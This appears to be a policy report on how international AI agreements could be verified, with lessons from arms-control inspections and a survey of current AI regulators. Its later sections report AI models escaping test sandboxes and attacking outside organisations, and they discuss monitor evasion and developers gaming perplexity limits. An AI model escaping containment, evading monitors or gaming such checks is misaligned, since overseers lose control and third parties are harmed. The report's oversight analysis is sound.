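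The score also measures what a treaty says, regardless of how it was carried out. New START scores 56.84 even for the years after March 2020, when nobody carried out an inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention scores almost 19 despite having no inspectors. START I scores less than two points higher than New START, although Wasil and colleagues note that only START I kept inspectors permanently at missile factories. The ranking is a fair guide to which treaties have the most demanding rules, but judging their results requires going back to the cases.

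### Combining evidence

Inspectors have generally done better with several kinds of evidence than with one, as at Al Hakam, where purchasing records revealed what the samples had missed. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, write that no measure is a "golden key". They describe a programme that began in 1993, under which Russia diluted weapons uranium and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Monitors followed the material from weapons grade to its final use by combining shipping documents, uranium measurements and continuous monitoring of the process.

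Inspectors have also needed outsiders to tell them where to look. Revill and colleagues found that others, not the IAEA, have historically detected the significant breaches of nuclear safeguards. Libya, Romania and South Korea reported their own breaches. Wasil and colleagues write that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret work in 2002, and that inspectors then went in and confirmed the violations. The main exception is North Korea, where the agency discovered a plutonium discrepancy through its own sampling.

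Evidence from the public has become more useful, but it too needs to be combined with other evidence. Many observers first learned of the 2013 attack on Ghouta from YouTube videos. The videos showed that something terrible had happened, but people then argued over who had done it. After the attack on Khan Shaykhun, investigators could match the sarin with samples from the Syrian government's stocks.

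Combining sources of evidence helped in nuclear, chemical and biological cases, and no other general lesson has such broad support. The SALT I agreement is an exception. Satellites alone were enough to count missile launchers, which shows that one source can suffice if the rule is written around what that source can detect.

### Presence and deterrence

The claim that inspectors deter cheating depends heavily on Iraq, which exceeded UNSCOM's missile limits only after the inspectors had left. Hardly any other case allows such a clear comparison of a state's behavior with and without inspectors.

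In Syria, by contrast, reports of chlorine attacks from helicopters came in while inspectors were still supervising the removal of the country's declared chemicals. The chlorine did not come from the declared stocks that the inspectors were watching. Their presence probably made it harder for the government to keep those stocks, but it did not protect people from the chlorine attacks.

Iran is a different kind of exception because it did not hide its work, enriching uranium to 60 per cent in plants that inspectors were still visiting. Inspectors can deter a government that fears discovery, but they can do little to deter one that is willing to break a limit openly.

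Inspections also don't account for the whole difference in behaviour between inspected and uninspected countries. Governments that mean to break a rule often get rid of the inspectors first, as North Korea did in 2002. Those that behave well during inspections may do so partly because they had already decided to comply for other reasons.

### Who acts on a finding

Most findings have achieved little unless somebody with power was willing to act on them, as the panel on North Korea found when its committee deadlocked. Treaties seldom help, because they describe inspections in detail but say very little about penalties. Findlay (2020) explains in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement* that governments keep the penalties vague in case they become the target themselves. Automatic penalties might not be an improvement, since members could hesitate to find a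 state guilty if they knew severe punishment would follow. Expelling the offender is worse still, because it frees the state from the organisation's pressure.

Organizations and governments can also act without the official body. SWIFT cut off North Korea's banks without a decision by the UN committee. Revill and colleagues point out that interested governments, working outside the treaty bodies, led the efforts to restore compliance in North Korea in 1994, Syria in 2013 and Iran in 2015. The inspectorates had a supporting role in all three. A new inspectorate would therefore need powerful governments that cared about its findings, even if its own council had strong formal powers.

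Governments can also act against the evidence inspectors gather. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States, the government most willing to use force, relied on its own assessment of the Iraqi nuclear programme instead of the IAEA's conclusions.

### Pay, staff and independence

According to Findlay, UNSCOM, which borrowed many of its staff, seemed so close to Western intelligence agencies that the Security Council disbanded it prematurely. UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors, which gave it a better claim to independence.

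Formal independence has limits when a few members provide much of the money. In 2002 the OPCW's member states removed its director-general, José Bustani, a year into his second term, after he lost the confidence of the United States. An international tribunal later ruled in his favour and called the independence of international civil servants an "essential guarantee". Findlay leaves open whether the dismissal was political interference or a justified response to incompetence, but regards it as a warning that an inspectorate cannot risk losing the complete confidence of a major power.

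The INF inspection system worked even though nobody thought its inspectors were neutral. Each inspector was an official of one party to the treaty, and each government trusted its own people and did not have to convince anyone else. Independence becomes important when the findings have to persuade outsiders, as they did in Iraq. The argument for independence is sensible, but the direct evidence for it comes mainly from two scandals.

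Even when inspectors are neutral, the states that judge their findings may not be. India, Pakistan and Israel can sit on the IAEA's board and vote on whether other states are complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which none of the three has joined. In 2005 India, which had usually been lenient towards Iran, voted against it while negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States.

### Protection by a great power

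Revill and colleagues say the Security Council has often failed to enforce treaties when the accused was a permanent member or its close ally. In the cases above, though, Russia cast both vetoes that ended an investigating body, over Syria in 2017 and North Korea in 2024, so there is little evidence of how other permanent members would use a veto against inspectors.

Protection is also weaker outside the Council. No state has a veto in the governing bodies of the IAEA or the OPCW, so the OPCW's members could outvote Russia over Syria. This allowed the investigation to continue, but the Council, which could have imposed binding sanctions, remained blocked. Protection is not permanent either. Russia and China repeatedly let the Council impose sanctions on North Korea until 2017, and Russia ended the panel only after it had begun to need North Korean ammunition.

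When the accused is a great power, the other side has few options. Mayhew and colleagues think Russia and the United States should have made fuller use of their joint commission in the dispute over the 9M729 missile, because positions harden once an accusation becomes public. Similar commissions settled disputes under START I. But private talks work best on misunderstandings and technical problems. If Russia built the missile knowing it was illegal, as the United States believed, better talks were unlikely to make it give up the missile.

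## What an inspector could check in AI development

Suppose a group of governments agrees that developers must declare every training run of more than 10^26 operations. Runs of any size are allowed if declared, so a developer can break the rule only by failing to declare one. It could hide the run by recording it as other work in a data centre that inspectors know about, or by using chips that they don't know about.

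*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes two tasks for inspectors. They have to verify declared work by confirming that each model came from the computation its developer described and that its test results are genuine. They also have to rule out undeclared work by accounting for how the chips in known data centres were used the rest of the time, and by satisfying themselves that nobody has a large collection of chips elsewhere. Nuclear inspectors likewise check whether a declaration is both correct and complete.

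### The size of a large run

A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The length of a run is then

days = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second × 86,400)

because a day has 86,400 seconds. For 10^26 operations, 30,000 chips need about 96 days, 100,000 chips need 29, and 10,000 chips need 289. In every case the run takes about 2.9 million chip-days, a chip-day being the work of one chip for one day. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 30,000 of them need 42 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes.

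A data centre with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, so an undeclared run of 10^26 operations would take up 8 per cent of its capacity. If inspectors can account for more than 92 per cent, too little remains for such a run. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this compute accounting. It leaves far more room for error than inspectors have at a large plutonium plant, where an uncertainty of 1 per cent could hide enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. But a developer can spread a run over several sites, and across ten such data centres the same run would take up only 0.8 per cent of the combined capacity.

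### Following and counting the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to find, and engineers are getting better at distributed training, in which several data centres work on one model. Chips come from a narrow supply chain, so inspectors could record them at the factory and use sales documents to trace them to buyers.

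Records of chip sales show who owns how much computing power, who a company's customers are, and how much capacity a country has in total, but not how anyone trains a model. UNSCOM counted Iraq's Scud missiles in a similar way, using an outside supplier's figures. The supplier of AI chips, however, may belong to the country under inspection. Companies already keep the paperwork, but an inspectorate would need a register that covers every factory and would have to find the chips sold before the register began. Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the jobs that governments must start early. Smuggling would also leave gaps in the register.

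Inspectors can then visit data centres to check that the chips are where the register puts them. They do not have to look at every one. Say a company declares 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of the entries are false because those chips are somewhere else. The rule that the IAEA uses to choose containers gives

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

so 300 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one false entry. If only 100 entries were false, inspectors would need about 2,950 checks, and for ten they would need almost 26,000. Small thefts are harder to find but also matter less under this rule, since 1,000 chips would take nearly eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

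The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a false entry when they reach it, such as a dummy chip with a copied serial number. It also covers only the chips on the list, so an undeclared chip can never turn up in the sample, however many checks the inspectors make. The IAEA's inspectors in Iraq had the same problem with undeclared uranium before 1991.

Inspectors could count chips without new technology, and Scher and Thiergart think they could begin at once, with cameras to show whether chips leave the building between visits. Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Nothing travels more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres from the server. This method gives only a general location, and anyone who extracted the secret digital key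 that identifies the chip could reply from somewhere else. Chips would probably need better protection against tampering before rival governments could rely on it.

### Power, satellites and cables

Satellite photographs can already show a data centre's cooling equipment and power lines while exposing few secrets. But a 42-megawatt building that trains AI models looks much like one that streams films, and a developer who divided a training run among smaller buildings would attract less attention. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might have to monitor even sites with about 5,000 chips, because several such sites could work together.

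Power meters inside the building can show how hard the chips are working and when, which helps inspectors check the total amount of computing. It is much harder to tell from power use what kind of work the chips were doing, especially if a government is trying to disguise it. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might be able to tell if they had temporary access to the code and could record the pattern of power use for known tasks. That access would reveal far more of the host's secrets than the meters do.

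An inspector in a data center can count chips, read serial numbers, install cameras and trace cables, but cannot see what the chips are calculating. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting what the chips can do through their cabling, which an inspector can check. Chips would be wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still run a model that answers users' questions, because an answer of 1,000 words is only a few kilobytes, but the slow outside connections would make it hard to use in a large training run.

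Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would make it impractical to train a large model across them, because the groups have to share a correction for every number in the model at each step. For a model of 100 billion numbers, at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a single exchange takes about 27 minutes, and a run with 100,000 steps would take more than five years. Engineers can compress the corrections or exchange them less often, so the limit would need regular review. A major advantage is that inspectors can check the limit without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart expected it to need only minor changes to existing technology.

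### Six layers of verification

Chips used for training need fast connections, so inspectors there would need other evidence of what the chips had done. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three that use hardware and three that rely on people:

| Layer | How it would work | What it might expose | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of their own activity | Code, data and models, if the protection fails | Some features are common, but strong versions have unsolved problems |
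| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined intercept data passing between chips | Code, data and models, if the protection fails | Needs development |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate the total work, and trusted computers re-run samples of it | Working patterns, plus the code and data for the samples | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report breaches in private | Whatever the employee knows | Ready to set up |
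| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Whatever the employee lets slip | Needs little preparation |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and interception | Potentially anything | In use |

Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and limited the scheme to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so inspectors with several layers would still have evidence if one failed. The layers are slightly less independent than their description, "largely independent", suggests, because the network taps and the analogue sensors both depend on trusted computers to analyse secret data. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments can build a computer they both trust.

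### Records made by the hardware

Attestation by the chips could leave the smallest margin of error. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects data even from the owner of the machine. Companies use these features against hackers, but an inspectorate could adapt them so that a chip kept a signed record of its work. Software would compare this record with the developer's declaration, and the inspectors would learn whether the two matched without seeing the model.

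A government that wanted to cheat would have the chip in its own laboratory and years to work on it, whereas a hacker usually attacks from a distance. The other side might also distrust the chip's manufacturer. Scanning a finished chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design is a basic problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. Developers might have to replace many chips that were too insecure to rely on.

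Separate devices avoid some of this, because engineers could add them to chips already in use. A network tap intercepts the data that chips exchange, and its software checks for work that does not match the declaration. A more ambitious design, FlexHEG, puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with, and its case can destroy the chip if somebody tampers with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design and manufacture of suitable taps among the unsolved problems.

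If verification devices can also disable chips, a rival that gained control of them could shut down a country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors could also repeat some of the computation. The developer would keep the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. The inspectors would pick a snapshot at random, run the same code from that point on their own chips and check whether the result matched the next snapshot.

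With sampling, this takes little computing power. Suppose the 100,000-chip data centre divides its year's work into 100,000 equal entries. A hidden run of 10^26 operations would fill about 7,900 of them, and by the sampling rule, re-running 38 random entries would give a 95 per cent chance of including a false one. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips could do those re-runs in two weeks.

Secrecy makes it hard to check a developer's work by repeating it, because the inspectors' computer needs the model, the code and the data, the three things a developer most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, and call this "a tall order". Rounding can also make the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without accepting a false record. Baker and colleagues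 add that researchers still need tests for code and data designed to pass a partial re-run. In mid-2025 the method was a promising subject for research, but no inspectorate could have used it against a determined state.

### Employees as witnesses

Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal what meters don't record, such as a project's purpose or a hidden site's address. Both can start with little preparation. To limit the loss of trade secrets, Baker and colleagues would restrict reports to breaches of the agreement and keep them confidential. They consider it unclear how well either method would work, because that depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are.

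The arms control record supports that caution. Vladimir Pasechnik did not expose the Soviet biological weapons programme until 14 years after the treaty banning it took effect, while an undeclared training run might last only 96 days. Employees also face very different risks in different countries, so a programme that works in California may produce nothing where the state can punish a witness's family.

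AI may also reduce the number of people who could report a secret project, because the project would need fewer engineers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors.

A government can use national intelligence without the other side's consent, but the evidence is hard to share, as the United States found when it accused Russia over the 9M729 missile.

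### Whether access can replace technology

Scher and Thiergart say that the "vast majority" of the methods they examined needed years of research, but they still concluded that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Their main argument is that physical access can often substitute for immature technology. For example, a government that cannot trust a chip to report its location can send someone to look at it, and inspectors can check the cables if there is no reliable way to recognise training from a distance.

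The argument is convincing for counting chips and limiting what they can do together, but weaker for establishing what they calculated. The low-technology substitute for attestation is to let a foreign inspector examine the code and the model, which would expose the developer's methods. Advanced hardware matters mainly because it might let inspectors check a declaration without learning the secret behind it. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will and say it is needed. The history of Iraq, Iran and the test-ban talks suggests this kind of access for foreign inspectors may be harder to obtain than a new type of chip.

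An early agreement could rely on chip counts, cameras, cable limits and interviews. These would give fairly good evidence about declared chips, but much poorer evidence of whether a developer had disguised a large training run as a smaller or permitted one.

### How the threshold ages

All these methods look for 10^26 operations, but developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement at about sixfold a year. After two years a developer would need only a thirty-sixth of the computing:

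| Years after the rule | Operations for the same result | Chips needed for 96 days | Power | Share of a 100,000-chip data centre's year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 42 MW | 8% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 | 7 MW | 1.3% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 | 1.2 MW | 0.2% |

After two years the run would be far below the threshold, so its developer would not have to declare it. If governments lowered the threshold to cover it, inspectors would have to find a group of 830 chips that uses no more power than an ordinary factory. In a known data centre, they would have to account for 99.8 per cent of the computing. Faster chips would make both tasks harder.

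The figure of 830 chips may be somewhat too low. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. If the sixfold estimate mostly reflects gains on very large runs, a smaller project would benefit less, though it would still need far fewer than 30,000 chips.

How much the ageing matters depends on the rule's purpose. If governments fear a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, they have to lower the threshold as the ability takes less computing power to produce. If they mainly want to watch the most advanced developers, they can follow the largest training runs and ignore older abilities. UNSCOM never had to revise its 600-millimetre limit on missiles in this way.

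In December 2026, a compute threshold of 10^26 already looks out of date. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released this year used less than that, according to a statement by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of those models advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) adds that the figure covers all stages of training, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute.

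Vladimir Nesov replied in backslashN's discussion that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Kaplan had written about most Claude models, and Nesov thought the largest had probably taken more than 10^26 operations. His point is fair, and the threshold could be lowered, since a run of 10^25 operations would still occupy 3,000 chips for 96 days. But the sample rule would have missed most of a leading developer's models in the year they came out.

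Nesov had earlier estimated that one series of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now concluded that several of them had probably taken less than 10^26. An outside monitor that had to rely on such estimates could easily have accused Anthropic of failing to declare the models. The rule would also have to define an operation, because chips can do less precise arithmetic faster. The speed usually doubles, but by Nesov's figures Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast at lower precision.

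### Perplexity as a yardstick

A rule could instead limit what a model has learned, whatever computing it took. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

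log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ÷ N

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69.

Developers measure this score after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that OpenAI had published scores for 13 of its models, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and about eight months at the new one.

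Pachocki expects new and possibly transformative abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He did not say where the first limit should be.

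The proposal directly addresses the ageing problem, because a more efficient training method lowers the score no matter how few chips it uses. A test could also protect secrets fairly well, because the inspectors' software would run the model on a hidden text and report only a single number, much as the OPCW's blinded instrument reports only the chemicals on its list. The inspectors would have to confirm that the developer had given them the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests inside protected hardware that can verify the model's identity, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

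Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models get lower scores and would appear closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that developers could easily adjust for this, perhaps by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Developers would also need a common test text. OpenAI used its own private code, which it is unlikely to give to competitors.

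Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own scores and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them.

Perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers let a model practise tasks such as programming and reward good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but a lower ability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes that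 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own data, although almost three years of progress separate the models.

Kaplan also thinks developers could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the score gets worse but the model stays just as capable. Davidmanheim believes most other measures would be easier to manipulate, but agrees that a developer could deliberately spoil the result on a particular text. Keeping the text secret would help against this, but not against training methods that worsen the score on all text.

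The remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers who obeyed it to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training exercises for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to rebut. Perplexity could be useful in a declaration but a poor basis for a limit by itself.

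Kaplan would also measure the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measurements come closer to the dangers governments worry about. To check them, an inspector would need to test unreleased models and read a company's internal research records.

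## Who can inspect AI companies and state AI programmes now

In December 2026 there is no international inspectorate for AI. Some governments regulate the companies that sell AI in their territory, and some test models with the developer's consent. The five questions give these answers:

| Arrangement | Who may look? | At what? | Who judges? | How soon? | What happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
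| EU AI Act | European Commission officials and experts they appoint | Records and models offered in the EU, and sometimes offices there | The Commission, with appeal to the EU's Court of Justice | The first inquiry began months after the incidents | Fines or removal from the EU market |
| British and American testing institutes | Government scientists | Models that a developer agrees to share | The institute reports, and the developer decides what to fix | Sometimes before release | No penalty |
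| California's law, and New York's from 2027 | State officials, on paper | Safety plans and incident reports | State lawyers and courts | 15 days after discovery in California, 72 hours in New York | Fines |
| China's rules on generative AI | The internet regulator and other agencies | Services for the Chinese public | The same agencies | Before launch | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
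| Military AI | The state's own officials | Whatever their government lets them see | The same government | Outsiders cannot tell | The same government decides |

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the most detailed powers. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rules apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the duties. All developers must keep certain records about their models, and those with the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model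 is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The AI Office can ask a developer for documents, and the Commission can fine a developer that does not answer or gives misleading information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats these powers as the basis of the whole system, because officials cannot judge a developer's precautions without knowing what its models can do and how it trained them.

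If the documents are not enough, officials can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows tests to investigate a large-scale risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the source code, the files that make up the model and access to the computers that host it. They can have any level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logs of what they do, so that the developer cannot learn which tests they ran and train its next model to pass them.

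This is much deeper access than chemical inspectors have, since a chemical plant can use managed access to withhold its formulas. The EU protects secrets mainly by binding the people who see them to confidentiality. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. That is sensible after UNSCOM's experience with borrowed staff, but it could exclude many of the people who know most about these models.

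The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

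The Commission therefore gathers the evidence, judges it and sets the penalty. The United States cannot veto a case against an American developer the way Russia vetoed the investigations of Syria and North Korea, but it could threaten trade measures in response.

The AI Office is small for this work. Before the new powers took effect, it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors for chemical weapons, a field that changes far more slowly.

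### A right to enter offices

In July 2026 the EU also gave AI Office officials a right to enter company buildings. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they can copy records, question staff and seal rooms during an inspection. If a company resists, national authorities must help the officials, with the police if necessary. The Office can also impose daily penalties until the company complies. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is needed.

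The right to enter premises covers AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company has built on its own model. Separate rules for the model itself give officials access to its code and files but no similar right of entry. The right also applies only to buildings in the EU. Officials could enter an American developer's office in Dublin, but most of the people and chips that train its models are probably in the United States. For access to those, the Commission depends on the developer's wish to keep selling in Europe.

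### The first inquiry

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking skills broke out of an environment designed to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

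Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to the makers of the most advanced models worldwide. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

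On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any EU-based organisations.

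By then almost five months had passed since the OpenAI incident, long enough for a developer to finish a large training run. Some delay is understandable, because the Office could not compel anyone to answer until August. But an inspectorate that had to stop a dangerous training run before it finished would need to work much faster and could not wait for the developer to disclose the problem.

### Does the exemption for research apply?

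Both incidents happened during tests, and the European Commission says the Act does not cover research and development before a model's release. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and some lawyers think it does not.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires makers of the most advanced models to address risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. The duty to address development risks would have little effect if the Act exempted everything before release.

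The exemption is a strong defence if the models had not been released. It is much weaker for a model already on sale in Europe, because further tests are hard to describe as pre-release work. The outcome may therefore depend on which models escaped and when they went on sale.

The Commission may have even less power over a model that a developer never sells. The Act's introductory text puts purely internal use outside the rules on general-purpose models, unless that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this exemption covers a model that helps engineers build the next commercial one. Much of the AI-assisted research that Kaplan wants developers to measure may use models that European officials have no clear right to see.

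### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation employ scientists who test models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Both bodies depend on agreements with developers for access to models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release.

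Testers can get deep access this way. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the British institute versions of its models without the usual safeguards, as well as access to the reasoning of an internal safety monitor. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. The American testers found a way to take over the computer a user's ChatGPT agent was operating. Their attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

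A developer that has not signed an agreement is free to decline to take part, and the institutes cannot fine any developer that declines or delay its release. They can still test the public version, as any customer could. An institute that wants access to a developer's future models also has a reason to be tactful when it reports on existing ones.

These tests resemble the trial inspections that chemical companies hosted in the 1980s, but the institutes measure what a model can do. They cannot verify compliance with a limit because no government has set one.

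Voluntary access is common in Europe too. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model, according to Agence Europe, before the Commission could require it.

### Duties to report in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires some disclosures from developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

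Californian officials thus receive information about internal models that the EU may have no right to demand. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so an agent that escaped and hacked a website might not qualify. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The compute threshold also limits coverage, because according to Kaplan most of this year's Claude models fall below it.

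New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and is due to take effect in January 2027.

Both laws work like a system of declarations without inspectors. A false report is illegal, but officials don't carry out routine visits or tests that could expose one, so they would probably need an employee to tell them. California protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The EU's AI Office has a confidential online channel for people who work with AI providers. An employee in San Francisco can therefore report to both American and European officials, though the European ones can act only on breaches of EU law.

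### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, days after he met the heads of the largest American AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its leaders include Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Trump said it would coordinate the government's work so that the United States leads in AI, and would protect Americans. It is also supposed to consult AI companies, religious organisations and consumers, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

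*Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) pointed out that Trump did not say what powers the task force would have. The announcement gave it no right to inspect anything, but its leaders have some powers from their other jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can order companies to hand over information. In January 2024 it used this power on OpenAI, Anthropic and three of their investors and partners to study their business deals. American intelligence agencies can watch AI projects abroad by national technical means. The task force could combine these two kinds of evidence, but its first stated aim is to win the race, which would make it a poor judge of whether American companies should slow down.

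### China's filing and testing rules

China checks many AI services before the public can use them. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer.

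Much of this testing concerns political content, discrimination and people's legal rights, so a good result is weak evidence about whether the model could help to make a weapon or escape its developer's control. The regulators' other powers are more useful for dealing with those risks. They can inspect a service, make the company explain its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend the service.

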